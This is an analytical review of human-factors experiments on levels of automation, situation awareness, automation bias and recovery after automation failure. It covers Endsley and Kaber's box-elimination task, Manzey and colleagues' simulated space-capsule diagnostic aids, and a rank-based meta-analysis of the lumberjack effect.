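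| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer | Better understanding, worst recovery |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding |

The computer does not steadily take over more functions as the level number rises. From level 6 to level 7, it takes over all the generating, but all the selecting goes back to the person. At level 8 the computer takes over the selecting, and part of the generating goes back to the person. A straight line fitted to the level numbers would therefore be hard to interpret.

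Participants watched boxes of different colours and sizes move at different speeds towards a deadline in the centre of the screen. They earned points for eliminating a box and lost points when one reached the deadline. A half-eliminated box earned nothing. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so participants needed a strategy for choosing which to eliminate first.

The students completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, at random intervals, and the students had to work manually for one minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked SAGAT questions.

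While the automation worked, it helped most with implementation. Participants dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they decided what to do and the computer helped carry it out or did so alone. Endsley and Kaber found that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This is a bad result for decision support, which designers often present as friendly automation because it advises and leaves the person in charge. In a fast task, reading the computer's suggestions and adding one's own seems to take more time than the suggestions save.

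The levels of automation rank differently by the number of boxes that reached the deadline. Participants let the most through under manual control and the fewest at levels 7 and 8. They could deal with more boxes in total and still miss more of the important ones, so a designer has to decide which measure matters before calling a level good.

### Better understanding, worse recovery

In this experiment, the levels of automation that harmed recovery were not the same as those that harmed awareness, contrary to what the simple version of the situation-awareness explanation predicts.

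Participants understood the situation better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where they did not have to select options alone, than at the other levels, including manual control. They recovered better at levels where they took part in implementing actions, for instance by picking targets one at a time. Recovery was worst at levels 3 and 8, where they could queue targets in advance: after a failure, they took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes.

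Participants at level 8 therefore had some of the best understanding scores but some of the worst recoveries. Participants at level 2 had some of the poorer understanding scores, but they shared in the implementation and did not suffer the loss that followed at level 3. How well people at a given level understood the screen did not predict how well they would cope with a failure.

The comparison with manual control is just as hard to explain. In the navigation experiment, people who did the task by hand understood the situation (Level 2) better than people with the expert system. Here, Level 2 was poorer under manual control than under full automation, even though both experiments used the same measure and shared an experimenter.

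A defender of the theory could reasonably answer this second problem by pointing to workload. The boxes kept coming, nobody could eliminate them all, and participants who had to choose and act had little time left to think about priorities. Endsley and Kaber also found lower workload when the computer did the selecting. Endsley's theory treats attention as a limited resource, so taking work away should raise awareness when people have too much to do, even if it lowers awareness when they have too little. In her talk, Endsley describes good performance as people being involved and aware without having too much to do. But on this account, "automation lowers awareness" is no longer a general claim. Predicting whether awareness will rise or fall requires knowing how busy the person was, and the theory doesn't specify how busy is too busy.

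Kaber and Endsley's data do not support their version of this explanation very well. They suggest that people who had to select options as well as monitor and plan had less time to perceive the targets. That should have lowered Level 1 scores, but the only significant differences were at Level 2.

The separation between understanding and recovery is harder to answer. One possible reply is that the SAGAT questions may have covered the wrong thing. The levels differed on questions about the priority of tasks and how far along they were, but to take over quickly, a participant also needed to know that the computer had stopped working. Endsley distinguishes awareness of the system from awareness of the automation that runs it, and a person could have plenty of the first and little of the second. Kaber and Endsley give a similar explanation for the slow recoveries, which is that people who could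 queue targets were thinking about future tasks and so ignored the present state of the system, including the computer's failure.

This is plausible, but it means that participants' attention was in the wrong place, which is one of the rival explanations. It would be a finding about situation awareness only if participants gave worse answers at levels 3 and 8 when asked what the computer was doing.

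It is also hard to reconcile with the 1999 paper's broader conclusion that taking people out of implementation harms recovery. The computer did all the implementing at levels 3 and 5 to 10. If that alone caused the harm, levels 9 and 10 should have been at least as bad as level 3, where the person still planned and chose everything. But slow recovery stood out in the queuing conditions. In her talk, Endsley calls these conditions the "most out-of-the-loop", which is an odd description of level 3 under the ten-level scheme. If she describes them that way because people recovered slowly, the description cannot also explain the slow recovery.

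A second reply is that awareness is necessary for a good recovery but not sufficient. Endsley's model treats awareness and performance as separate, so someone at level 8 who has not picked out a box by hand for several minutes could know exactly which box to pick and still be slow to do it. But then something other than awareness caused the slow recovery, and the theory explains only the drops in performance that come with a drop in awareness.

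Uneven practice is a more likely cause here than loss of skill in the usual sense. Participants who worked manually or shared in the implementation used the controls throughout, while those at higher levels of automation used them for only a minute at a time. Participants were unlikely to forget a manual skill in a ten-minute trial, especially since they had to use it three times in each trial with failures.

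There may also be less of a pattern to explain than there seems. If the experimenters divided the trials equally among the levels, each level had six trials with failures and six with freezes, for a total of 18 failures and 18 freezes. That is fewer freezes than Endsley recommends for SAGAT. Comparing the four levels with better understanding against the other six uses more data (72 freezes against 108), so that result is more reliable than the score of any single level. The finding that Level 1 and Level 3 did not differ is less reliable, because small samples often miss real differences. The results at Level 8, which are the strongest evidence against the simple theory, come from a few participants.

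### Is an intermediate level best?

These experiments are the main source of the popular design advice to automate only to a medium degree. Manzey and colleagues, citing Endsley and Kiris, explain the reasoning. The more automation does, the more it should improve performance and reduce workload. When it fails, the harm comes from operators' lost awareness and manual skill, and staying partly involved should protect against both losses. A medium degree of automation should therefore capture much of the benefit and avoid much of the harm. Manzey and colleagues add that few researchers had tested this systematically and that the results were mixed.

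No level of automation was best on every measure in Kaber and Endsley's data. Operators dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, missed the fewest at levels 7 and 8, and had the best understanding at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10. They recovered better from failures when they took part in implementing the actions. Levels 2 and 3, both counted as intermediate and only one step apart, had very different results after a failure. The data therefore support a narrower conclusion than that of Kaber and Endsley, who present them as support for intermediate levels and expect the safety benefits to carry over to foundries, refineries and nuclear power plants.

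Advising designers to let the person carry out some of the actions is more useful than advising them to choose a medium level of automation, because who carried out the actions is what made the difference to recovery, at least for students eliminating boxes. But this sacrifices some routine performance, because people benefited most in routine work from having the computer carry out the actions. How much routine performance a designer should give up for better recovery depends on how often the automation fails and how bad the failures are. In a game where it fails three times in ten minutes, recovery matters a lot. A plant whose controller fails once in five years gets far more routine benefit per failure, but a single slow recovery there could do enough harm to outweigh all of that benefit.

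The experiment also provides little evidence about complacency, fading vigilance and the decay of manual skill, which Kaber and Endsley list among the problems that intermediate automation would reduce. Ten minutes is too short for skill to decay or for vigilance to fade much, and failures every few minutes tend to keep people from becoming complacent.

In *Design of Automation for Telerobots*, Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) used a more realistic task, in which people operated a simulated telerobot (a robot controlled from a distance) that handled nuclear materials. More automation improved routine performance and reduced the workload operators reported, but when the automation failed, operators did better if they had kept more of the control. The trade-off is therefore not limited to the task with coloured boxes, though this study was also a simulation, run by some of the same researchers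 with much the same scheme of levels of automation.

Kaber and Endsley used the box task again in a 2004 paper on adaptive automation, in which control passes back and forth between person and computer during the task. Low levels of automation gave the best performance, while intermediate levels gave higher awareness without any gain in performance. Awareness and performance diverged as before, this time with no automation failure to complicate the result.

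Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, seems to describe the same experiment. Thirty participants eliminated boxes while watching a gauge as a second task. They worked at level 3, 4, 6, 9 or 10 of the ten-level scheme, and the share of time under automation ranged from none to all. That share had little effect on situation awareness or main-task performance compared with the level of automation. It mainly affected how hard people found the work and how well they watched the gauge.

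Awareness did not fall as the share of time under automation grew, which slightly weakens the idea that people lose situation awareness simply by spending time away from the controls. The tasks the computer performed mattered more than how long it performed them, which fits passive processing better than fading vigilance. Sessions lasting hours might produce a different result.

### Does awareness carry the effect?

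The claim that awareness mediates recovery means that automation slows people down by way of lower awareness. Some invented numbers show why it is not enough to find that automation worsens both. Suppose people who choose routes manually get 70 per cent of the Level 2 questions right and need 20 seconds for a decision after the failure. People who had the expert system get 50 per cent right and need 26 seconds. The expert system has lowered the score by 20 points and added 6 seconds. How many of the 6 seconds are due to awareness depends on a third number, the time that each lost point costs among people who had the same amount of automation:

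seconds due to awareness = points lost × seconds per point

If people who score 10 points lower than others in the same condition take 3 seconds longer, each point lost adds 0.3 seconds and awareness accounts for all 6 seconds. If they take 1 second longer, awareness accounts for 2 of the 6 seconds and something else accounts for the other 4. If they take no longer, awareness accounts for none of the 6. The group averages are the same in all three cases.

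Endsley and Kiris showed that low awareness corresponded with slow decisions after the failure. That would be unsurprising in the first two of the three cases and perhaps in the third, which would also produce it if one looked only at the averages for each condition. The result supports the theory, because the theory predicts it and it could have come out otherwise, but it does not provide the third number.

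The experiment with the boxes is less suited to finding it. Kaber and Endsley measured awareness in one pair of trials and recovery in another, which was sensible, since a freeze just before a failure might have changed how people responded to it. But as a result, nobody knows what any participant understood when the computer stopped. At best, one could test whether participants who generally scored well on SAGAT also generally recovered quickly. The averages by level, the easiest evidence to get, go against mediation at level 8.

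Even a good third number would leave some doubt, because people who understand the routes well may also be quicker at arithmetic or more used to driving, and would then decide faster whatever the expert system had done to their awareness. To rule this out, experimenters have to change awareness themselves. They could give two groups the same automation and, shortly before the failure, tell one group what the situation is and what it means. If that group were still slower than people who had worked manually, the cause would have to be something other than lost awareness, such as lack of practice at choosing and acting. The briefing would need to avoid hinting at the failure, because a warning would speed people up whether or not they understood the situation.

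## A simulated life-support system: commission errors and the return to manual control in one experiment

Manzey and colleagues gave participants a wrong diagnosis and, later in the same session, returned them to manual control. They also logged every reading that participants opened, so one can check whether those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at the evidence against it. Skitka had to infer from written scenarios that people who follow wrong advice have not looked at such evidence.

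### A space capsule with hidden readings

The 56 participants, all engineering students, supervised the simulated life-support system of a remote space capsule. The system controlled oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a fault occurred. Nine faults could occur in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, including a blocked valve, a leaking valve and a defective sensor. Each fault set off an alarm, and the participant then had to identify the cause and pick the right repair from a menu. A repair took 60 seconds, during which the participant had to keep the oxygen or nitrogen in range by hand. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stayed red and the participant had to continue controlling the supply by hand.

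The display hid its tank levels, flow meters and history graphs. Clicking on one opened it for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to confirm or rule out most diagnoses, but the hardest faults also required two test actions on the system, because two different faults produced the same readings. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and, about twice a minute, click on an icon as soon as it appeared.

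One group of 14 participants worked manually throughout. Three other groups of 14 each had an aid that named the fault. The "diagnosis aid" only named the fault, the "advice aid" also listed the actions to take, and the "full aid" also carried out those actions once the participant confirmed. In the terms of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, these aids extend as far as information analysis, action selection and action implementation, respectively.

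The session had five blocks of 40 minutes, with six faults in each. Everyone worked manually in the first block. The aided groups had their aid for the next three blocks and worked manually again in the fifth. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed one extra fault at the end of the fourth block. Participants had trained on the system for several hours and had passed a test on how to identify each fault. The experimenters had told the aided groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and had warned them to check its diagnoses.

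| Group | What the participant still did | Time to issue the right repair, with the aid | Time oxygen was out of range, with the aid | Result on the wrongly diagnosed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Everything | | | 1 of 14 got it wrong |
| Diagnosis aid | Plan and carry out the actions | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 followed the aid |
| Advice aid | Carry out the actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 followed the aid |
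| Full aid | Confirm | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 followed the aid |

While the aids worked properly, their users diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91 per cent in the manual group. Aid users were also faster and found the work easier, and the full aid helped most.

One of these benefits looks suspicious, because users of the full aid acted on the diagnosis more than seven seconds sooner even though all three aids displayed the same diagnosis at the same moment. On the hardest faults, they opened the readings but tended to skip the test actions. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people who never had to operate the controls after sending a repair order also stopped operating them before sending one.

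### Eighteen people who followed the wrong diagnosis

The aid's wrong diagnosis misled 42.9 per cent of the diagnosis-aid group, 50 per cent of the advice-aid group and 35.7 per cent of the full-aid group. In the manual group, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard. The aid's mistake raised the error rate from about 7 to 43 per cent.

The three aided groups did not differ significantly, but a difference of one or two people in groups of 14 is very weak evidence either way. If a higher degree of automation made commission errors moderately more common, this experiment would probably have missed it.

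Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and the other seven had checked incompletely. This does not fit well with the idea that people simply accept the aid's output instead of looking. It also differs from two earlier experiments by members of the same laboratory, in which 21 and 75 per cent of participants made a commission error and most of those people had not checked properly.

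The log also showed that participants who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who accepted it spent the same time as usual. The two groups had not differed in this way during the 18 correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the 11 had probably looked without seeing. They compare this with inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

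Timing alone can't establish that. Anyone who notices a contradiction will stop and look harder, so noticing may have caused the extra seconds. Someone who noticed it and immediately decided to trust the aid would have been as quick as someone who noticed nothing. The experimenters called the evidence inconclusive, which is why they ran a second experiment.

### Working without the aid again

Manzey and colleagues measured the return to manual control by comparing each aided group's fifth block with its first. The share of correct diagnoses did not change significantly, and participants identified faults faster than at the start, presumably because they had practised. So there was no return-to-manual decrement in diagnosis, even though the aid had supplied the diagnoses for two hours.

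The one sign of a loss was in how long the oxygen stayed out of range. Participants who had used the diagnosis aid or the advice aid improved considerably between the first block and the fifth. Those who had used the full aid got slightly worse. The difference was only just significant (F(1,38) = 4.46, p < .05), and the experimenters report it for a comparison that pools the diagnosis and advice groups. There is a good reason to pool them, since both groups had kept operating the controls. Still, the experimenters call the evidence weak, and it is. (There is also a small puzzle about who is in it. After technical problems, 38 aided participants should have remained, but the statistic implies 40.)

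Manzey and colleagues read the result as a decline in skill, but "missed practice" may describe it better. Users of a diagnosis or advice aid controlled the system manually for a minute with each repair, so over 18 faults they got at least 18 minutes of practice that users of the full aid did not. Users of the full aid ended up roughly where they had started, but behind the others, who had improved.

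The experiment did not measure situation awareness, so the data cannot rule out that low awareness caused the same pattern. But awareness had little chance to affect the results, because the fifth block began after a short break and an alarm still announced every fault. Participants did not have to notice that the aid had stopped, or take over in the middle of a fault with an outdated picture of the system. They began each fault from much the same position as the manual group. The lack of a decrement in diagnosis is therefore weak evidence about how an operator would perform if the aid crashed halfway through a repair.

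The result fits Endsley and Kaber's finding with the moving boxes that recovery depended on whether people had taken part in carrying out the actions. It also fits one detail that Manzey and colleagues report from Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, that decisions slowed most among people who had only approved the expert system's choice. The critical group, with fourteen people, was too small to settle the matter, though according to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), a pooled analysis by Onnasch and colleagues also found that performance after a failure deteriorates as the degree of automation rises. People also used the aid for only two hours, and skills that pilots or doctors might lose over months of disuse would hardly begin to fade in that time.

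### Asking people what they had seen

The second experiment used 88 engineering students, all with the full aid. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as the participant accepted or rejected it. They then asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened, and how the critical readings compared with each other. This method resembles a SAGAT freeze, but the questions came just after the decision and covered only the current fault.

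Of the eleven people who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings, according to the log. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly say what they had seen. Three of these four reported that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower than normal. The fourth could not say how two readings compared, although he had opened both. Only one person in the experiment knew all the contrary facts and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

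Manzey and colleagues do not sort these errors by Endsley's levels, but they translate fairly easily:

| What the participant did | Number | Where awareness failed |
|---|---|---|
| Left a necessary reading unopened | 6 | Level 1: the participant never had the fact |
| Opened the readings but reported a wrong value | 3 | Level 1: the participant looked but did not take the fact in |
| Opened the readings but could not relate them | 1 | Probably Level 2, since the relation shows which fault it is |
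| Reported everything correctly and followed the aid | 1 | Neither level: the participant knew and decided badly |

Ten of the 11 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis lacked at least one fact that contradicted the aid, whereas only four of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the necessary readings. This comparison is much better evidence than error counts alone that commission errors go with low awareness. It also supports Skitka's conclusion that people rarely read the contrary evidence and then discount it.

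There are two reasons to be careful with this evidence. First, contradictions are memorable, so the 77 may have remembered the readings well because they had caught the error. They might have remembered little of the same readings if these had matched the diagnosis. Second, the three people who reported a normal flow may have seen the low figure, dismissed it, and then answered with what the diagnosis had led them to expect, much as the professional pilots "remembered" signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. This seems less likely when the question comes immediately after the decision, but a questionnaire can't rule it out. The question would have to come before the decision, and that might prompt people to look again.

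Calling the six incomplete checks "a failure at Level 1" only repeats that the person did not look. The three people who opened the flow reading and got it wrong are more interesting for the theory, because an observer who recorded only their clicks or gaze would have counted their checks as complete.

### An explanation by attention

Ten of the 11 errors are best explained by people withdrawing attention from the check. Some opened fewer readings, while others showed no outward sign of inattention because they made the usual clicks without thinking about the readings. Raja Parasuraman and Manzey had proposed this kind of explanation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, where they treat complacency and most automation bias as essentially the same thing. In their account, an operator with several tasks moves attention away from the one that automation seems to be handling,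 and the result depends on the person, the situation and the automation together.

Manzey and colleagues add two feedback loops. In the first, each time the aid is right, the operator trusts it a little more and checks a little less. Nothing bad happens, and the effort saved encourages the operator to keep checking less. In the second, the aid fails, the operator's trust drops and checking recovers. The researchers expected the second loop to be much stronger than the first.

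To test this, they divided the 88 participants into four groups of 22. Two groups received the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session after five correct ones, and the other two received it after 20. Within each pair, one group had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total who followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
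| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| An earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

A failure of the aid had the effect Manzey and colleagues expected, but its successes did not. If each correct diagnosis made people a little more careless, 20 correct diagnoses should have led to more errors than five. Overall, there were five errors after 20 correct diagnoses and six after five, and among people who had never seen the aid fail, there were half as many errors after the longer run. Trust ratings rose over the first three blocks, but people did not check significantly less from one block to the next. Manzey and colleagues write that both loops determined checking and errors, but for the loop that runs on success, their data support only the effect on trust.

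Participants had already practised with an aid that was always right, so those who had not experienced a failure may have been as careless by the first block as they were going to get. A two-hour experiment also could not have detected a slower decline in care over weeks.

The attentional account and the situation-awareness explanation both say that the operator attends less and therefore knows less. They differ when a person attends fully and still fails to understand, which describes at most one participant in the second experiment. Endsley and Kiris had found the opposite pattern in route planning, where participants still knew the basic facts but understood them less well. Differences between the two tasks probably explain this. Nobody had taught participants in the navigation task what a given combination of distance and traffic meant. Participants in the space-capsule task had drilled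 for hours on what each combination of readings meant, so anyone who took in the readings was likely to understand them. Attention may be a nearly complete explanation when an expert checks a familiar kind of fault, but it may not be when someone is working out an unfamiliar situation.

### When checking less is sensible

The attentional account treats incomplete checking as a bias. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency, since it can be sensible to look rarely at a source that hardly ever goes wrong. To judge whether an operator was complacent, one has to compare how often she looked with how often she should have looked.

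For every fault, Manzey and colleagues worked out which readings were necessary to verify the diagnosis and counted how many of those each participant opened. In the first experiment, participants opened an average of 93.5 per cent of the necessary readings, and the average stayed at that level. They opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary. The researchers call this optimization, a reasonable term because it saved work without making the check any less complete.

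Their standard answers only half of the objection, however, because it specifies how much checking is enough to catch every wrong diagnosis but not how much is worth the trouble. Suppose that a complete check takes ten seconds (an invented figure) and always catches a wrong diagnosis, and that the aid is wrong once in 19 faults, as it was here. The operator then spends 190 seconds on checks to catch one wrong diagnosis. She saves time by never checking if a wrong repair only adds two minutes of work, but she should check every time if it might leave a crew without oxygen. The students received €70 for completing the study and no crew depended on the simulated system, so some of them may have judged correctly that the stakes were low.

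*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closer to what Moray and Inagaki wanted. It assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds the way with the lowest cost. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constantly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Surprisingly, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. That may be peculiar to the costs in the model, since an operator with a nearly perfect system would ordinarily have less reason to look.

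Whatever the right standard is, the objection is a much better defence of people who opened too few readings than of people who opened them all but did not take them in. Someone who skips a check at least saves time for other work. The participants who did not take in the readings used the clicks and seconds that a check requires and gained nothing. That is hard to justify as the best policy unless avoiding the mental effort of comparing two numbers matters a great deal.

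### More automation, better diagnosis

An experiment with an earlier version of the same task gave a seemingly opposite result. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, compared three levels of support. At the low level, a computerized guide helped the operator search for the fault. At the medium level, an expert system diagnosed the fault and advised on recovery. At the high level, the expert system also carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. The support failed completely in a tenth of the trials.

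When these failures occurred, the time people needed to identify a fault increased less at the high level of automation than at the medium level, although the advice to keep operators involved implies that people at the high level should have suffered most. This may be because people at the high level did not have to carry out the recovery while the automation worked. The record of which readings they opened suggests that they used the time to study the fault. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that more automation can improve an operator's understanding of faults if it frees attention and the display makes it easy to gather information.

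Yet in the later experiment, participants with the full aid spent less time checking than those with the diagnosis aid. A difference in design may explain this. In the 2002 experiment, the automation waited for a fixed interval in which the operator could veto its plan, so operators gained nothing by approving quickly and might as well use the time to look around. In the later experiment, the full aid acted as soon as the participant confirmed, so quick approval finished the task sooner. Both groups had spare attention, but only the veto design gave people a reason to use it to examine the fault. Nobody has shown that this is the explanation, and Manzey and colleagues also point to strong practice effects in the 2002 data. It would be easy to test by giving the same aid with and without a fixed waiting time.

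The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different skills. Lorenz and colleagues found a difference in how fast people identified faults. In the later experiment, no group got worse at diagnosing faults, and the full-aid users fell behind only at keeping the oxygen in range. An operator who leaves the controls to automation might well get better at understanding faults and worse at using the controls. Manzey and colleagues describe the 2002 experiment inconsistently. In their introduction, they present it as evidence that a higher degree of automation can help, but in their discussion they cite it as agreeing with their own finding that medium automation has the advantage. The summary by Lorenz and colleagues supports the description in the introduction, though the discussion may refer to some other measure, such as manual control.

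### A night without sleep

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, found that tired people made fewer commission errors than rested people. If these errors came from inattention, tired people should have made more. Thirty-two engineering students each completed two sessions with the space capsule, one during the day and one from 4 to 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the diagnosis aid and half the full aid. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was in the daytime for 16 of the students and at night for the other 16.

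Seven of 16 participants followed the wrong diagnosis by day, and one of 16 did at night. The sleepy participants opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent by day, and spent about three seconds longer on verification. But they also responded more slowly to the icon and rated their effort higher. Reichenbach and colleagues think these participants knew they were impaired and compensated by taking more care. They may also have guessed that the experiment was about mistakes people make when tired, and tried hard to avoid them. Under either explanation, people have at least some control over how well they check.

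The seven who erred by day had opened only 61.5 per cent of the readings needed to check the wrong diagnosis, while the nine who caught it had opened all of them. Incomplete checking separated the two groups well here, but in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues most of those who erred had opened everything. The mix of skipped and inattentive checks evidently varies between samples, so the 11 cases in the second experiment are a poor basis for judging which is more common in general.

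In the same study, participants with the full aid had more difficulty returning to manual control at night than by day, while participants with the diagnosis aid did not. So being tired made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but made it harder for those who had used the full aid to work without it. This result matters more for the question of a common cause, because if both problems came from poor awareness of the system, more careful checking should have reduced both. An easier explanation is that checking protects against commission errors, while the return to manual control depends on something else, such as practice at the controls and the energy to use them. However, the evidence that the return was harder at night is borderline (p = .05 for the time to identify faults and p < .09 for oxygen), and fatigue may simply have its greatest effect when work suddenly gets heavier.

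### Failures as training

Although all the participants in these experiments had been told that the aid might be wrong and that they should check it, 43 per cent of the aided participants in the first experiment followed it into an error. In the second, meeting one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session cut the number who followed the last wrong diagnosis from nine of 44 to two of 44. With so few errors, the size of the effect is uncertain, and an exact test gives a p-value of about .05, but the result is consistent with the participants' checking during the session. Those who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings over the four blocks, compared with 92.0 per cent for those who had not, and did not take significantly longer to send their repair orders.

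After the early failure, the operators' trust in the aid fell sharply and then rose slowly over the next blocks, but their checking stayed nearly complete. A manager who asked them how much they trusted the aid would have thought the lesson was wearing off, although they were still acting on it. Manzey and colleagues could not tell from two-hour sessions whether the checking would last for months.

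The kind of failure people experience also seems to matter. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on the same kind of task. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, and the others only heard that failures might occur. Afterwards, those who had experienced the missed alarms made fewer omission errors and monitored more closely for faults that the aid might miss. But they were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, and they checked diagnoses no more carefully.

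This is what we would expect if people judge an aid's silence and its messages separately, as Jackson and colleagues found with simulated drones. It counts against the idea that experiencing failures works by lowering trust in the aid as a whole, because lower overall trust should have reduced both kinds of error. Trainees therefore need simulator sessions in which the aid goes silent as well as sessions in which it gives wrong messages, and instructors have to know in advance how the aid can fail.

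### How reliable the aid has to be

The figures from the first experiment allow a rough estimate of when such an aid is worth having. Call the aid's reliability r, the share of faults that it diagnoses correctly. Participants without an aid were right about 91 per cent of the time. Participants with an aid were right almost always when the aid was, and 24 of 42, or 57 per cent, did not follow it when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy is therefore

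accuracy with the aid = r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0.57

The aid improves accuracy when this is greater than 0.91, which means

r > (0.91 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.34 / 0.43 ≈ 0.79

So the aid helps overall once it is right for more than about 79 per cent of faults. In the experiment it was right for 18 of 19, or 95 per cent. At that rate the formula gives an accuracy of about 98 per cent, well above the accuracy of manual work, even though the aid misled 18 people. The threshold corresponds to a failure rate of about 21 per cent, very close to the one in five at which Skitka's cockpit aid would have stopped being useful, but the tasks were so different that the agreement may be coincidence.

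The calculation assumes that faults the aid gets wrong are no harder than the rest. That was true enough here, because the experimenters chose the fault and 13 of 14 manual participants solved it, but a real aid is likely to fail on unusual faults, which people also find difficult. The calculation also assumes that everyone who rejects a wrong diagnosis then finds the right one. It treats all errors as equally bad and leaves out any time or effort the aid saves. The catch rate it uses comes from only 42 people, so the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 42 to 71 per cent, which puts the threshold between 69 and 84 per cent.

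The weakest assumption is that the catch rate stays at 57 per cent whatever the reliability. That figure comes from the first failure people met after a long run of success. An aid that was wrong for one fault in five would have failed about twice in the first hour, and its users would probably have learned to check it. In the second experiment, 42 of 44 people who had already seen a failure caught the next one, or 95 per cent. With that catch rate, the formula implies that the aid improves accuracy however unreliable it is, because manual accuracy was 91 per cent. The second experiment had no manual group and its participants had more practice, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But an aid that fails often enough to keep people alert could do less harm per failure than one that fails once a year.

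## Eighteen experiments pooled, and the contrary results from nuclear control rooms

The experiments described so far used small groups and gave conflicting results on whether more automation makes recovery harder. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments, including several by Endsley and her collaborators and the ones with the simulated space capsule. They were testing the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The hypothesis is that a higher degree of automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

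In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a computer system that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate when it works properly. When it fails or makes an error, their performance should suffer more than it would with a less automated version.

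### Turning experiments into ranks

A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, but few of the 18 experiments had reported them, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated, with manual work at the bottom, and ranked the results from worst to best. Systems whose results did not differ significantly shared a rank.

They compared the two rankings using a correlation called Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1. To calculate it, take every possible pair of systems in an experiment. A pair scores +1 if the more automated system had the better result, −1 if it had the worse result, and 0 if the results tied. Then

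tau = sum of the scores / √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in result)

The first life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues had three aids and therefore three pairs. After losing their aids, users of the diagnosis aid and the advice aid did equally well, so that pair scores 0. Both groups did better than users of the full aid, so the other two pairs score −1 each. All three pairs differ in automation and two differ in result, which gives

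tau = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.816

Onnasch and colleagues list this value for the experiment's return to manual control. The value does not depend on the size of the loss. Manzey and colleagues had called their evidence weak, but the value would have been the same if users of the full aid had let the oxygen run out.

An experiment with two systems can only score −1, 0 or +1, so even a borderline difference gets the most extreme score. The sleep-loss study with the space capsule compared two aids and scored −1 for the return to manual control, although the evidence that the return was harder was borderline.

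Tau also measures only how consistently results rise or fall as the degree of automation increases. If people recover best with a low degree, worst with a medium degree and in between with a high degree, two pairs score −1 and one scores +1. Tau is then −0.33, which looks like a mild lumberjack effect. One of the two studies by Lorenz and colleagues has this value. They had found that people identified faults faster after a failure with a high degree of automation than with a medium degree.

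### The average results

Onnasch and colleagues averaged tau across the experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | < .001 |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | .03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | .05 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | .11 |

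(The published p-value for workload is .056, but the published t-value of −1.284 gives about .11 with 12 experiments.)

The benefit in routine work is clear, with positive values in 12 of 16 experiments. This is the least surprising result, since designers have little reason to build automation that hinders routine work.

The harms are less certain. Five of the nine values for the return to manual control are negative, as are five of the 11 for situation awareness. A one-tailed test does not check for an effect in the opposite direction. This is defensible when a theory makes a clear prediction, but Endsley and Kaber had already found better understanding at several high levels of automation. Two-tailed tests give p-values of about .06 for the return to manual control and .10 for awareness.

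The 18 experiments are also not all independent of one another. Of the nine that measured the return to manual control, three came from Endsley and her collaborators and at least three others used some version of the life-support simulator. If something peculiar to that simulator makes recovery harder with a full aid, the average includes that effect several times.

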